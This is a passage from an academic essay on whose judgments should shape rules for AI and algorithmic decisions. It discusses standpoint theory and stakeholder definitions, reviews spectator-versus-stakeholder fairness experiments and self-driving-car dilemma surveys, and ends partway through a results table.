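Standpoint theory explains why outsiders may get those reasons wrong. The philosophers Sandra Harding and Alison Wylie argue that what people can easily find out depends partly on their social position, and that people in subordinate positions can learn things that those above them miss. Part of the explanation is practical. A domestic worker has to understand her employer's habits and moods to keep her job, while the employer needs to know very little about her. Similarly, an applicant whom several banks have refused may discover that the online form has no place for a second part-time job. The form's designers may never notice, because the fault doesn't affect them.

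Neither philosopher thinks this knowledge comes automatically with the position. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), Wylie rejects the idea that oppressed people know better simply because they are oppressed. Standpoint theorists distinguish a social location, which a person simply has, from a standpoint, which people achieve by thinking critically about their location, usually together. A refused applicant who sees only her own form letter may conclude that she made a mistake on the application. She and her neighbors can see a pattern only once they compare letters. Subordination may even hide the problem from the people it harms. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention women who support decisions that keep them in a dominated position, and regard such cases as particularly difficult.

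This matters for elicitation because a bank that surveys a thousand refused applicants one at a time may collect their frustration but miss what they could have worked out together. A debt advice center that has handled hundreds of refusals may know more, even if some of its staff have never applied for a loan. Harding argued that researchers should start from the lives of marginalized people, and researchers who are not marginalized themselves can also do this.

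Knowing more about a decision does not give someone the right to make it, whether they are a statistician or a loan applicant. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think experts should influence a decision by giving reasons that persuade others, and the same seems right for people whose expertise comes from being refused a loan.

### The owner of a for-profit prison

A prison owner is a better test of these arguments than a refused applicant, who is a sympathetic figure. To argue against loose definitions of a stakeholder, Ajmani and colleagues imagine a system that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a defendant will offend again. The prison owner doesn't use the system, but if it overestimates the risk, judges may send more people to prison, which would make the owner more money. Under value-sensitive design, the owner is a stakeholder whose perspective designers should value, because the system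 affects the owner.

Ajmani and colleagues borrow a remedy from research on organizations, which is to restrict the group to legitimate stakeholders. These are people to whom there is a moral or contractual obligation beyond the basic duties owed to everybody, such as respect for human rights. The designers need not value the owner's perspective, because the owner has no special moral claim and is not a paying client.

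This limit gives the intended answer, but it has two problems. The owner fails the contractual part of the test only because someone else is paying. If the prison company bought the software for the court, the owner would have a contract and count as legitimate, even though that is when there would be most reason to keep the owner away from the design. The moral part requires designers to know whom they have obligations to before they decide whom to ask. A bank that believes it owes nothing to an applicant's children won't ask the family, so it won't hear from them why it might.

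The limit also fits badly with another of Ajmani and colleagues' cases, an alien whom the people of Earth have elected to make policy for them. The alien lives light-years away and nothing on Earth can affect it, so it is an almost pure spectator. They count it as a legitimate stakeholder because voters chose it. But the election gives the alien authority without showing that anybody has an obligation to it, which their definition requires.

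Their second proposal keeps the wide definition but gives priority to members of systematically marginalized groups, a standard they take from critical race theory, which studies how racism works through law and institutions. A previously convicted defendant from a racial minority would then take priority over the prison owner, who would still be a stakeholder. Designers who used this ranking would have to defend the theory behind it.

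We may not need to decide whether the owner counts as a stakeholder. If we measure stakes by human flourishing, extra profit is a small stake compared with years in prison, and a say proportional to stakes would give the owner very little power. On Scanlon's test the owner may object to an accurate system, but the objection looks weak compared with a defendant's. The owner may also know something useful about how prison contracts work, and designers can learn it without giving the owner a vote. The bigger practical danger is influence outside the formal process. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count bribery, manipulation and the strength of organized groups as illegitimate sources of power, and admit that they have no way to adjust people's formal shares for all of them.

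### Who speaks for those who cannot

Young children, people not yet born and animals may have a great deal at stake in a decision, but none of them can take part in it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that everyone's interests should have effective representation in proportion to the stakes. People should represent themselves as far as they can, and a trustee should take over the rest of their share. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recommend age thresholds for children, which are crude but carry no stigma because everybody passes through them. They don't conclude that parents should get extra votes. Parents usually know what their child needs now, but they have no special insight into the child's long-term political interests, which the whole electorate can represent.

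Goodin says that a good guardian must know the other person's interests and be willing to act on them. He suspects that grandparents, being more disinterested, would cast children's votes better than parents would. Nobody today meets either requirement for people in the distant future. If everyone has two children, a person alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, about 300 years from now (Goodin's figure of 256 is a slip). Nobody can take a personal interest in so many strangers, each of whom has over a thousand other ancestors in the same position. Goodin would protect future people through legal duties, perhaps with a commissioner to complain when governments break them. He thinks a democracy that ignores future people is to that extent undemocratic.

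Lagerspetz disagrees and argues that representation is a form of participation only if the people represented can authorize their representative, which the unborn cannot do. Appointing someone to speak for them may improve a decision, but it does not satisfy any right they have to take part. This seems correct, and it brings back the questions about disinterested judges. Like Smith's spectator, a trustee for future people has to imagine their situation, and they cannot hold her accountable or tell her if she is wrong.

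Tests of justification also have difficulty covering everyone affected. Habermas's discourse is open to anyone capable of speech and action, which leaves out animals and infants. Scanlon suggests that people could justify their principles to a trustee who stands in for an animal. Utilitarians object that this explanation is roundabout. On their view, torturing an animal is wrong because it hurts the animal, whatever a trustee might say. Scanlon's test can include future people more easily, because it depends on what they could reasonably reject, and they need not be present for that. But if a different policy would have led to different people being born, it is hard to say who could complain that the chosen policy made them worse off.

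### The principle in AI ethics

AI ethicists have adopted the all-affected principle without settling most of these disputes. Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, researchers at Google DeepMind, told the magazine Nautilus that everyone affected by AI technologies should have a say in the principles that govern them. They said a key unresolved problem is how to gather these views fairly from across the globe, and repeatedly as opinions change. Their own experiments used a veil of ignorance, which hides from people the stakes that are supposed to entitle them to a say. They said that choosing the principles would also require democratically legitimate procedures.

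*The Right to AI* (2025) cites Dahl and Habermas together for the claim that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people they affect. However, Dahl's principle gives people a right to participate, while Habermas's sets a condition that a valid norm must meet. *Democratising AI* (2023) says that decisions about AI should reflect the will of the people they affect, but it aims for people to accept the process as fair, even if they disagree with the decision. A company could achieve that acceptance without sharing any of its power.

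*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likewise holds that those affected should have a say, and adds that it may matter a great deal which body adopts the rules and where its authority comes from. For example, a company could consult people in every country about its chatbot and still decide the rules itself.

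## Money experiments that compare spectators with stakeholders

Economists have tested how far self-interest distorts judgment by giving people real money to divide. The simplest test is the dictator game. One person, the dictator, receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much of it to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would pass on nothing, yet dictators give away about 30 percent on average. It is unclear whether they think 30 percent is fair, or think half is fair and keep some of the other person's half anyway.

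In *Social Preferences and Moral Biases*, Croson and Konow (2009) compare stakeholders' choices with those of spectators, who have no share in the money. They call the gap between the two a moral bias when it is due to self-interest. They take half as the fair amount if a spectator would split the money equally, so the dictator's shortfall of 20 percentage points would be a moral bias.

### Ten dollars, then twenty

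Croson and Konow had 300 undergraduates play an extended version of the game. Two players, here called Ann and Ben, share $10. In half of the groups, Ann decides whether Ben gets $0, $2, $4, $6, $8 or $10. In the other half, a random draw picks one of the same six splits. The experimenters announce only afterwards that there is another $20 to divide between the two, so Ann cannot have been generous earlier in the hope of a reward.

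In some groups, Ben divides the $20 and keeps whatever he does not give to Ann, which makes him a stakeholder. In the others, Cora divides it as a spectator, and she receives $20 however she decides. Ben or Cora decides in advance how much to give Ann after each of the six possible first splits. Thirty people made this decision in each version.

Suppose Cora only wants Ann and Ben to end up equal. The two sums add up to $30, so each should have $15. If Ann kept $8 of the first $10, she needs another $7. For every extra dollar Ben got in the first stage, Ann needs one more dollar in the second, which is a slope of 1. Across the six splits, she receives an average of $10 in the second stage.

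| Who divides the $20 | Average to Ann after her own choice | Slope | Average to Ann after a random split | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (stakeholder) | $6.49 (standard deviation 2.66) | 0.93 | $8.23 (2.45) | 0.70 |
| Cora (spectator) | $9.66 (0.99) | 1.28 | $10.13 (0.41) | 0.98 |

After a random split, spectators came very close to equalizing, while stakeholders gave Ann $1.90 less. After Ann's own choice, the gap was $3.17. The $3.17 estimate is rough because each group had only thirty people, and the true gap could plausibly be between $2.10 and $4.20.

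Most of the stakeholders contributed to the gap between the two groups, which reflects many people keeping a little extra rather than a few taking everything. Of the thirty stakeholders who responded to Ann's own choices, only one gave her nothing, but thirteen gave less than the stingiest spectator. Half of the spectators gave her exactly $10 on average, compared with only four stakeholders.

Spectators also agreed with one another far more than stakeholders did, as their small standard deviations show, so a small panel of spectators would give a steadier average than a small panel of stakeholders. But agreement was easy to reach because Croson and Konow deliberately left out any information about need, effort or merit, and without it equal totals are the only obvious rule.

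### Reward and punishment

The slopes measure how strongly people responded to the first split. After a random split, a slope of about 1 means that a spectator is only evening things out. After Ann's own choice, spectators gave her $1.28 for each extra dollar she had given Ben, so they were also rewarding or punishing her for what she had done. Ben responded less strongly than Cora, even though he was the one who gained or suffered from Ann's choice.

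Ben and Cora punished Ann for choosing a low amount much more than they rewarded her for choosing a generous one. When Ben had received $4 or less, he gave Ann $3.67 on average if she had chosen the split and $6.19 if chance had, a difference of $2.52. Cora gave Ann $5.92 and $7.78 in the same two cases, a difference of $1.86. When Ben had received $6 or more, Cora gave Ann $13.39 if Ann had chosen the split and $12.49 if chance had. Ben gave Ann slightly less when she had chosen the generous split ($9.32) than when chance had ($10.28). Neither of these last two differences was statistically significant.

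Croson and Konow conclude that stakeholders punish more and reward less than spectators, but the evidence on punishment is weak. Their test compares how much each group gave Ann overall, but stakeholders gave her less even when chance had made the first split. The punishment was a cut of $2.52 by stakeholders and $1.86 by spectators, a difference of 66 cents. The published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 78 cents, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence on reward is somewhat better but still borderline. Stakeholders clearly kept more for themselves throughout.

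### The spectator's choice as the standard

Croson and Konow measure moral bias against a spectator's choice, so by their definition a spectator cannot be morally biased. They take this standard from Adam Smith, but their experiment does not test whether it is the right one.

Suppose Ann kept $8 and gave Ben $2. Ben may be angry, while Cora, who only reads the numbers, may not be. Croson and Konow acknowledge that a stake might set off emotions that spectators lack, and reply that they aim to separate out such effects. But someone who thinks victims see unfair treatment more clearly than onlookers do would not call Ben's anger a bias. When a random draw decided the split, Ben has no grievance against Ann, so the $1.90 gap in that case is hard to explain as anything but self-interest. Any effect of his grievance would have to be in the further $1.27 that appears when Ann chose the split, and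 that increase is too uncertain to say much about.

"Moral bias" also covers two different failings. Ben may have persuaded himself that he deserves the extra money, or he may know that keeping it is unfair and keep it anyway. Croson and Konow do not try to separate the two. The difference matters to anyone who uses people's judgments to write rules for an AI system, because survey respondents say what is right without having to hand over money. If Ben knows what is fair, he could still be a good survey respondent.

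### Does information close the gap?

In *The Moral High Ground*, Konow (2008) tested whether stakes affect what people say is right by asking 1,383 students how much somebody "should" get or do in six hypothetical disputes. In one dispute, a pulp mill discharged waste into a river, and the students said how far the government should make it cut its pollution. Some imagined living near the mill, some imagined working there, and the spectators read that it was in another part of the country. Although no money was involved and everyone had to say what was right, the opposing sides differed by an average of about 14 points on a 100-point scale across the six disputes. The spectators' average was always between those of the two sides.

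Konow then told some students how different cuts would affect the residents and the workers. The opposing sides' answers converged, and across all the disputes the gap fell to under 3 points and was no longer significant. These facts also reduced the variance of the answers by more than 40 percent among both spectators and stakeholders. Other students learned only what the labor union and the local homeowners' association wanted, which reduced the gap to about 8 points. When students received both kinds of information, the gap stayed at 8 or 9 points. Learning what the groups wanted seems to have partly offset the benefit of learning the consequences.

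Konow used spectators' answers to decide which facts were relevant. He called a fact relevant if it strongly shifted their average answer, and irrelevant if it made no detectable difference to spectators who already had the relevant facts. He sometimes rewrote the material until it met these tests. He points out that this is not circular, because the tests use spectators' averages while the main results concern the gap between stakeholders and the spread of answers. But the method would classify a fact as irrelevant if only the mill workers could see why it mattered. It also favors facts that would sway almost anyone, which makes agreement more likely. The study shows that the right facts can bring opposing sides together, but it doesn't show that outsiders would always know which facts those are.

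Stakeholders in these disputes also only imagined their stakes, and people may choose differently when the stakes are real. In one of nine earlier money experiments that *Blind Spots* (Konow, 2005) re-analyzed, dictators dividing an imaginary $5 said they would keep 62 percent of it, while those dividing a real $5 kept 78 percent.

Another experiment in that review, by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, shows that the effect of information depends on who has it. Two players bargained over how to divide lottery tickets. One would win $20 for holding the winning ticket and the other would win $5, so their expected winnings were equal only if the $5 player got 80 percent of the tickets. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player was not noticeably fairer, and the tickets were divided much as they were when neither player knew. When the $5 player knew both prizes, the split moved significantly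 toward equal winnings, because that player now had grounds to insist on a larger share.

Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, found something similar with the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. When players had less information, proposers made less generous offers and responders accepted unfair ones more often. A bank that explained its scoring rule only to its own loan officers might therefore see little change, even if the same explanation would give applicants a good reason to object.

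Extra information can also increase disagreement. Konow found that when the information let people apply either of two fairness rules, such as equal tickets or equal winnings, they tended to choose the one that gave them more.

### When people have earned the money

In most of these games the experimenter provides the money, so nobody has a better claim to it than anyone else. In *Equity versus Equality*, Konow, Saijo and Akai (2016) had 432 students in Los Angeles and Osaka earn the money by preparing letters for mailing. They paired fast workers with slow ones, pooled each pair's earnings and had one person divide the total. In one version that person was a spectator, in another a member of the pair who never learned who the partner was, and in a third a member who had first met the partner face to face.

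The main question was whether people would pay each worker in proportion to the letters prepared or split the money equally. Among spectators, 81 percent of decisions were closest to proportional pay, compared with 57 percent among anonymous stakeholders and 45 percent among stakeholders who had met. Equal splits made up 19, 30 and 49 percent of decisions in the same three groups. Very few stakeholders took nearly all the money.

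The slopes tell the same story in another form. For each additional percentage point of the letters a worker had prepared, spectators gave that worker 0.96 points more of the money, anonymous stakeholders took 0.67 points more for themselves, and those who had met the partner took 0.47 points more. A slope of 1 would be exactly proportional and a slope of 0 would ignore the work altogether. The regression lines that Konow and colleagues fitted to the decisions make it possible to work out roughly what a slow worker and a fast one would receive:

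| Who divides the money | Share for a worker who prepared 30% of the letters | Share for a worker who prepared 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Spectator | 30% | 78% |
| That worker, anonymous | 44% | 78% |
| That worker, after meeting the partner | 44% | 68% |

Konow and colleagues attribute their results to differences in what people find fair. They argue that proportional pay is the rule for strangers and that people care more about equality as their relationship becomes more personal. The table seems to support this only partly. Anonymous fast workers kept just what a spectator would have given them, while anonymous slow workers took a good deal more. The people who moved toward equality were mostly those who profited from it, so they seem to have chosen the rule out of self-interest.

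Meeting their partners led fast workers to give up about 10 percent of the money that a spectator would have let them keep. Self-interest cannot explain this, but embarrassment might, and so might a sincere belief that colleagues should share. These workers departed from the spectator's standard by being more generous than it required, so a stakeholder who disagrees with spectators is not always being selfish.

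Spectators in both countries paid close to proportionally, with slopes of 1.06 in the United States and 0.88 in Japan, although the researchers had expected Japanese students to favor equality more than Americans did. With 24 spectators in each country, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It does show that spectators don't always split money equally. They equalized when they knew only how much money the two people had, and rewarded work when they knew who had done it.

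### Spectators with positions of their own

Spectators with nothing to gain can still differ from one another. Aguiar and colleagues tested this with 192 students in Germany, in groups of three stakeholders and one outsider. An arbitrary procedure gave the stakeholders unequal starting sums. Everyone then proposed how to divide another 180 units of experimental money, worth €18, among the three stakeholders, and the researchers carried out one proposal chosen at random. They repeated this for twelve rounds with different starting sums.

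The stakeholders decided behind a simple veil of ignorance, knowing the three starting sums but not which was theirs. Some of the outsiders were detached observers who always started with the same amount. The others received a low, medium or high starting position, like the stakeholders, but knew which one. Neither kind of outsider could gain from how they divided the 180 units.

Detached observers proposed equal final outcomes in 68 percent of their decisions, veiled stakeholders in 57 percent, and the outsiders with a position of their own in 54 percent. Because the starting sums were arbitrary, Aguiar and colleagues treat equal outcomes as the fair result. By that standard, the detached observers made fair proposals most often.

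The other two groups seem to have fallen short for different reasons. People behind the veil of ignorance didn't know their positions, but they still knew their own attitudes to risk, and these affected what they proposed. Cautious people tended to equalize, which protected them if they turned out to be at the bottom. People who said they liked taking risks proposed more unequal outcomes, and some gave most of the money to the top position in the hope that it was theirs.

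Outsiders with a position of their own had nothing to gain by taking sides, but they still favored the stakeholder who shared their position. When those with a low position departed from equality, they gave the low stakeholder about 20 units more than detached observers did. The difference was 18 units for the middle position and 7 for the top, though the statistical evidence is solid only for the low position. These amounts are small (20 units is €2), but an arbitrary label was enough to produce the favoritism. A homeowner on a panel about the bank's scoring rule might similarly favor applicants who own homes, even if she never intends to borrow.

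Spectators' choices can also depend on how the question is laid out. In *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, Telle and Tjøtta (2023) told 206 American online workers about a pair of people who had each chosen an even chance of $4 or nothing over a guaranteed $1.40. One had won and the other had lost. About half of the spectators typed how much of the winner's money to transfer to the loser. The rest first had to tick either "I want to redistribute" or "I do not want to redistribute", and were asked for an amount only if they chose to redistribute.

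With the extra screen, the share of spectators who left everything with the winner rose from 12.3 to 38.0 percent, and the share who split the money equally fell from 41.5 to 31.0 percent. The monetary choices were the same in both versions, since a spectator could always type zero. Telle had found a similar effect in an earlier round of the experiment. Telle and Tjøtta could not tell whether the screen offered a way out of an awkward decision, gave people time to think, or made leaving the money alone seem respectable.

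The design of the page affects how biased a winner appears, which is a problem for measuring moral bias. Spectators who typed an amount transferred $1.69 on average, while those who saw the extra screen transferred $1.02. A winner who voluntarily gave the loser $1.02 would look selfish by the first group's standard and perfectly fair by the second's.

### What people think is right and what they think others think

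Stakeholders and spectators have mostly disagreed so far, but *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) found no such disagreement about how socially appropriate different gifts are in a dictator game. At Maastricht University, 76 students played the game with €10 and then rated each possible gift from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Another 38 students, the spectators, rated the same gifts without having played.

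A student could earn €10 if her rating of a randomly chosen gift matched that of another student in the same role, so she had to guess what others would say, regardless of her own opinion. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber had devised this method, and the spectators in Maastricht gave much the same ratings as those in Krupka and Weber's study.

Dictators, recipients and spectators gave nearly identical answers. Keeping the whole €10 was rated very inappropriate by 89 percent of dictators, 84 percent of recipients and 84 percent of spectators, and about 80 percent of each group rated an equal split very appropriate. No difference between roles was close to statistically significant. With 38 students in each role, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but there is hardly any sign of one. Dictators could earn money by matching other dictators' answers, so if they had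 shared a more forgiving view of selfishness, they would have had a reason to express it.

In *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences*, Rustichini and Villeval (2014) asked 83 students in Lyon which ways of dividing money were fair in three games, including the dictator and ultimatum games. The students answered with a range, such as 43 to 53 percent for the other player. At least a week later, they played the games for real money and then answered the fairness questions again.

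After playing, students generally called a wider range of divisions fair than before. Those who had behaved more selfishly shifted their judgments furthest toward what they had done. This shift was larger in games where the other player could not retaliate than in the ultimatum game, where a stingy offer risked rejection. The self-deception had limits, since the most selfish players still did not call their own decisions fair. Rustichini and Villeval admit that they could not isolate the effect of experience with the games, which a group that answered twice without playing in between would have helped them do. But experience alone would not obviously lead selfish players to change their minds more than generous ones.

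Erkut and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing personal norms, which are what a person believes is right, from social norms, which are what a person believes most others consider right. Rustichini and Villeval asked about personal norms, which people can adjust to excuse themselves. The matching task measures social norms, and a dictator who has just kept €10 still knows what other people think of that. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in whether they paid for answers and whether they questioned the same people twice, so these two studies alone can't show how much of the contrast is due to the kind of norm.

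The distinction matters when judgments are used to set behavioral norms. Suppose the bank asks a refused applicant whether it is fair to use home addresses. Her answer may partly reflect her refusal. If the bank instead rewards her for predicting what most applicants would say, her answer will probably be less self-serving, but it will be about other applicants' opinions rather than about fairness. If most people in town wrongly believe that riverside families don't repay their debts, a matching task that pays well would accurately record that prejudice and reward anyone with a good objection for leaving it out.

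Asking people for their personal norms might give a developer more sincere answers, but ones that are harder to turn into one rule. Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, predicts from a simple model that reflecting on what is right makes people less selfish but also more polarized, if some of them care mainly about equality and others about efficiency.

### Small sums and serious harm

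Some evidence counts against the common complaint that people reveal little about their morals when only $10 is at stake. In the experiments that Konow re-analyzed, dictators kept about the same share of a real $10 as of a real $5. Proposers in the ultimatum game also claimed about the same share whether the sum was $10 or $100. What people can justify may matter more than the amount. *Examining the Role of Fairness in High Stakes Allocation Decisions* describes nearly 200 dictators who divided as much as $100 each. When they had reason to believe that a very low offer was fair, only 8 to 12 percent of them gave anything.

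But losing a $100 windfall is much less serious than losing a home or being jailed before trial. Students in these experiments usually leave with more money than they brought. A defendant who may lose his freedom could be far more biased than Ben was over $20, or he could think about the decision far harder than any student would. The experiments don't show which, so it would be a mistake to scale up the $3.17 gap.

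Most of the participants were students at a handful of universities. Konow sees no obvious reason why the effect of having a stake should be specific to one group of people. That may be true of the effect's direction, but its size could differ between groups. Real decision subjects also differ from outsiders in much more than their stake. The experimenters usually chose the stakeholders by lot, which is a good way to isolate the effect of self-interest. Banks don't choose whom to refuse a loan by lot, and refused applicants differ on average from outsiders in their incomes, neighbors and experience of banks.

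The most serious limitation is that Cora knew everything about the game that Ben knew. Both had the same instructions and the same six possible splits, and nothing in Ben's life outside the laboratory affected the right answer. An outsider judging a loan application may not know that seasonal work explains a gap in someone's income, or that the form has no space for a second job. These experiments measure how a stake affects judgment when the stakeholder has no extra knowledge, which is the situation most favorable to the spectator.

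## Experiments on self-driving cars and AI assistants that vary the judge's position

Experiments on how self-driving cars should behave in a crash ask people to judge as outsiders or to imagine having a stake, because researchers cannot expose them to a real crash. In the money experiments, researchers can give a student a real $20 to divide. The imagined stakes in the car experiments are much higher, since someone in the scenario usually dies, but participants cannot lose anything themselves.

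The largest collection of outsiders' judgments about AI comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Visitors saw two pictures of an unavoidable self-driving car accident, one where the car stayed on course and one where it swerved, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example, the brakes fail and the car will kill either a woman crossing against the signal or a man crossing with it. The scenes varied in nine ways, including how many would die, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and how old they were. Each visitor got 13 scenes, according to *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023), though some did not finish.

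Some 2.3 million volunteers judged nearly 40 million scenes, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* (2018). The volunteers came from 233 countries and territories. Their three strongest preferences, according to MIT News, were to spare people over animals, many lives over few, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included many in Asia.

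Like the strangers in the bank's survey, these visitors were spectators of each case. But most had a stake in any general rule for self-driving cars, since almost everyone walks or rides on roads. They also had little reason to think hard, because nothing happened to them whichever picture they chose.

### Approving of one car and buying another

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked people about their own interests more directly in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They ran six online surveys in which Americans imagined riding in a self-driving car. In the first, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how carmakers should program such cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize deaths), and the median answer was 85.

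They were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, sometimes a family member, and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they were to buy each type of car. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A program that would kill the passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car to buy.

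Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because each person does best if everyone else's car saves the most lives while her own protects her. A law could require all cars to save the most lives, but on average respondents opposed such a law, even when it would sacrifice one person to save ten. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without the law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could increase deaths overall if it discouraged people from buying cars that crash less often.

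In the money experiments, it was unclear whether people who kept too much thought it was fair or knew it wasn't. By contrast, many of Bonnefon's respondents evidently held a demanding moral view and still wanted an exception for themselves. The same people gave different answers about what is most moral, what other people's cars should do, what they would buy and what the law should require, so it matters which question a developer asks. The legal question comes closest to asking for a behavioral norm that applies to every car, and fewer people supported the sacrifice when asked that question.

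### Assigning people to the car or the road

Bonnefon's surveys had no questions about what the pedestrians would want. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) included such questions in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers*. In their first experiment, 325 people, mostly students in Düsseldorf, were randomly assigned to judge as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. They saw sketches of a car heading toward one, two, five or ten pedestrians. The car could either hit the pedestrians or crash into an obstacle and kill its only passenger. A line under each sketch reminded participants of their role, and they had 15 seconds to say how the car should act.

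When there was one pedestrian, people in the pedestrian role were much more willing to sacrifice the passenger than people in the passenger role were. The published test statistics imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points. Observers fell in between, about 10 points below the pedestrians and 30 above the passengers. With ten pedestrians, the gap between pedestrians and passengers shrank to 10 to 15 points, and most people in every role would have sacrificed the passenger.

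Mayer and colleagues repeated the experiment with an older group from an online panel. They then reversed the numbers in two more experiments, with one pedestrian on the road and up to ten passengers in the car. The table shows how much answers differed between roles in each experiment, using a statistic called *w*. It is 0 when two groups answer identically, and by convention .1 is a small difference and .3 a medium one.

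| Participants | People at risk | Pedestrians and passengers | Observers and pedestrians | Observers and passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325, mostly students | 1 passenger, 1 to 10 pedestrians | .26 | .09 | .17 |
| 365 from an online panel | 1 passenger, 1 to 10 pedestrians | .23 | .07 | .17 |
| 312, mostly students | 1 to 10 passengers, 1 pedestrian | .22 | .12 | .11 |
| 388 from an online panel | 1 to 10 passengers, 1 pedestrian | .26 | .25 | .05 |

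Observers probably wanted mostly to save the larger group. They agreed with the pedestrians when there were more pedestrians and moved toward the passengers when there were more passengers. This would explain why the first two rows suggest that observers sympathize with pedestrians while the last row shows the opposite. When one life was at stake on each side, most observers chose to spare the pedestrian.

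As the number of pedestrians at risk grew, students' answers from the pedestrian and passenger perspectives converged. Older participants' answers converged much less and were still about 20 points apart with ten pedestrians at risk. Most of the money experiments also relied on students, so they may underestimate how strongly a stake affects non-students.

Many people nevertheless said on a questionnaire that they would sacrifice themselves. They might only have wanted to look unselfish, so Mayer and colleagues ran a fifth experiment to check. All 1,380 participants imagined being a single pedestrian whom the car could save by killing five passengers. Of the third who answered directly, 41.0 percent wanted the car to save the pedestrian.

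The others answered in a way that hid their individual opinions. Some of them read two statements together. One said that the car should sacrifice the five passengers to save the respondent, and the other said that the respondent was born in November or December. They gave a single answer, either that exactly one statement was true or that both or neither were. The researchers did not know anyone's birthday, so they could not tell what any one person thought, but they knew that about 15.8 percent of Germans have birthdays in those months. If nobody wanted the car to save them, 84.2 percent of the group would answer "both or neither", and if everybody did, only 15.8 percent would. If about 57 percent gave that answer, it would mean that 40 percent wanted to be saved.

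The indirect estimate was 40.1 percent, almost the same as the figure from the direct question. In earlier research, the indirect method had shown that many people described themselves too favorably. For example, 94.5 percent of people said outright that they washed their hands properly during the pandemic, but the indirect estimate was 78.1 percent. So the people who said they would sacrifice themselves were probably not lying to the researchers, though they may have been wrong about what they would do.

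Even if they were all right, their answers would not settle what the car should do. A woman's willingness to die for five strangers does not give a car permission to kill her neighbor, who may be among the 41 percent who refused.

### Whether observers are neutral

Croson and Konow measured everyone else's bias against the spectator's choice, but two other sets of crash experiments suggest that this standard is not very stable. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in the United States and Denmark that used pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. In the first, which required sacrificing either one passenger or one pedestrian, 22.8 percent of people in the pedestrian role chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 32.4 percent in the passenger role and 30.7 percent of observers. Across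 the first six studies, observers' choices were statistically indistinguishable from passengers' but differed from pedestrians'.

Frank and colleagues' data give little support to their suspicion that the observers thought like passengers because most of them often traveled by car. In the first six studies, neither having a driver's license nor frequent car use made a significant difference. In the seventh, people with licenses sacrificed pedestrians more often, but car owners and frequent car users did so less often.

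In the seventh study, 128 people in a Danish laboratory judged 28 scenes from all three perspectives, starting as observers. When they had up to a minute for each scene, they chose to sacrifice the pedestrians in 43 percent of decisions as pedestrians, 50 percent as observers and 58 percent as passengers. Under time pressure, the figures were 32, 39 and 55 percent. This time the observers' answers fell between those from the other two perspectives, as one would expect of neutral judges, but they still depended on how long people had to think. In the first study, time pressure had made more difference than the assigned role. The norm a developer learns by surveying strangers may therefore depend on how long they have to answer.

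In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) made the stake more vivid by having 184 people watch crashes in virtual reality from inside the car, as a pedestrian or as a bystander. If people play down an imagined danger because it seems remote, those who saw the car coming toward them should have been especially eager to save themselves.

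That happened in only one of the six scenes. When the car had to either hit two pedestrians or go over a cliff with its two occupants, passengers were less willing than pedestrians or observers to choose the cliff. When the car could hit a parked van instead of the pedestrians, nearly everyone, including the passengers, chose the van. People also showed no clear tendency to protect themselves when choosing between two groups of pedestrians. With so few people in each role, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it suggests that self-interest affects judgment mainly when the danger looks deadly.

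Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. In a scene that set a group including children against a larger group of adults, observers were among the least confident, whichever group they chose to save, apparently because of their detachment. Observers who chose to endanger the adults averaged 36 on a 100-point scale, while people standing in either group averaged more than 55.

Kallioinen and colleagues then showed 368 people online simpler animations with one to four pedestrians in the car's path. People in different roles disagreed about when a human driver should risk his own life to save pedestrians, but they largely agreed about what a self-driving car should do. Mayer and colleagues, however, found large disagreements about self-driving cars. One possible reason for the difference is that Mayer and colleagues' sketches came with a statement that somebody would die, whereas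 the animations stopped just before the impact.

### Imagining both positions at once

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik argue in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) that Bonnefon's respondents preferred protective cars because they had imagined the crash only as passengers, although every passenger becomes a pedestrian on getting out of the car. In Martin and colleagues' experiments, half of the participants read that they were the sole passenger in a car heading for ten pedestrians. The other half read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians. Some participants read the same stories about a stranger instead.

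Participants then divided an imaginary budget of £50,000 between a car that would swerve, killing its passenger, and one that would stay on course. The table shows the average amount they would spend on the swerving car in two experiments with 300 people each.

| Person in the story | Passenger only | Passenger or pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, first experiment | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| Stranger, first experiment | £30,300 | £41,400 |
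| Participant, second experiment | £22,000 | £39,200 |
| Stranger, second experiment | £30,700 | £40,400 |

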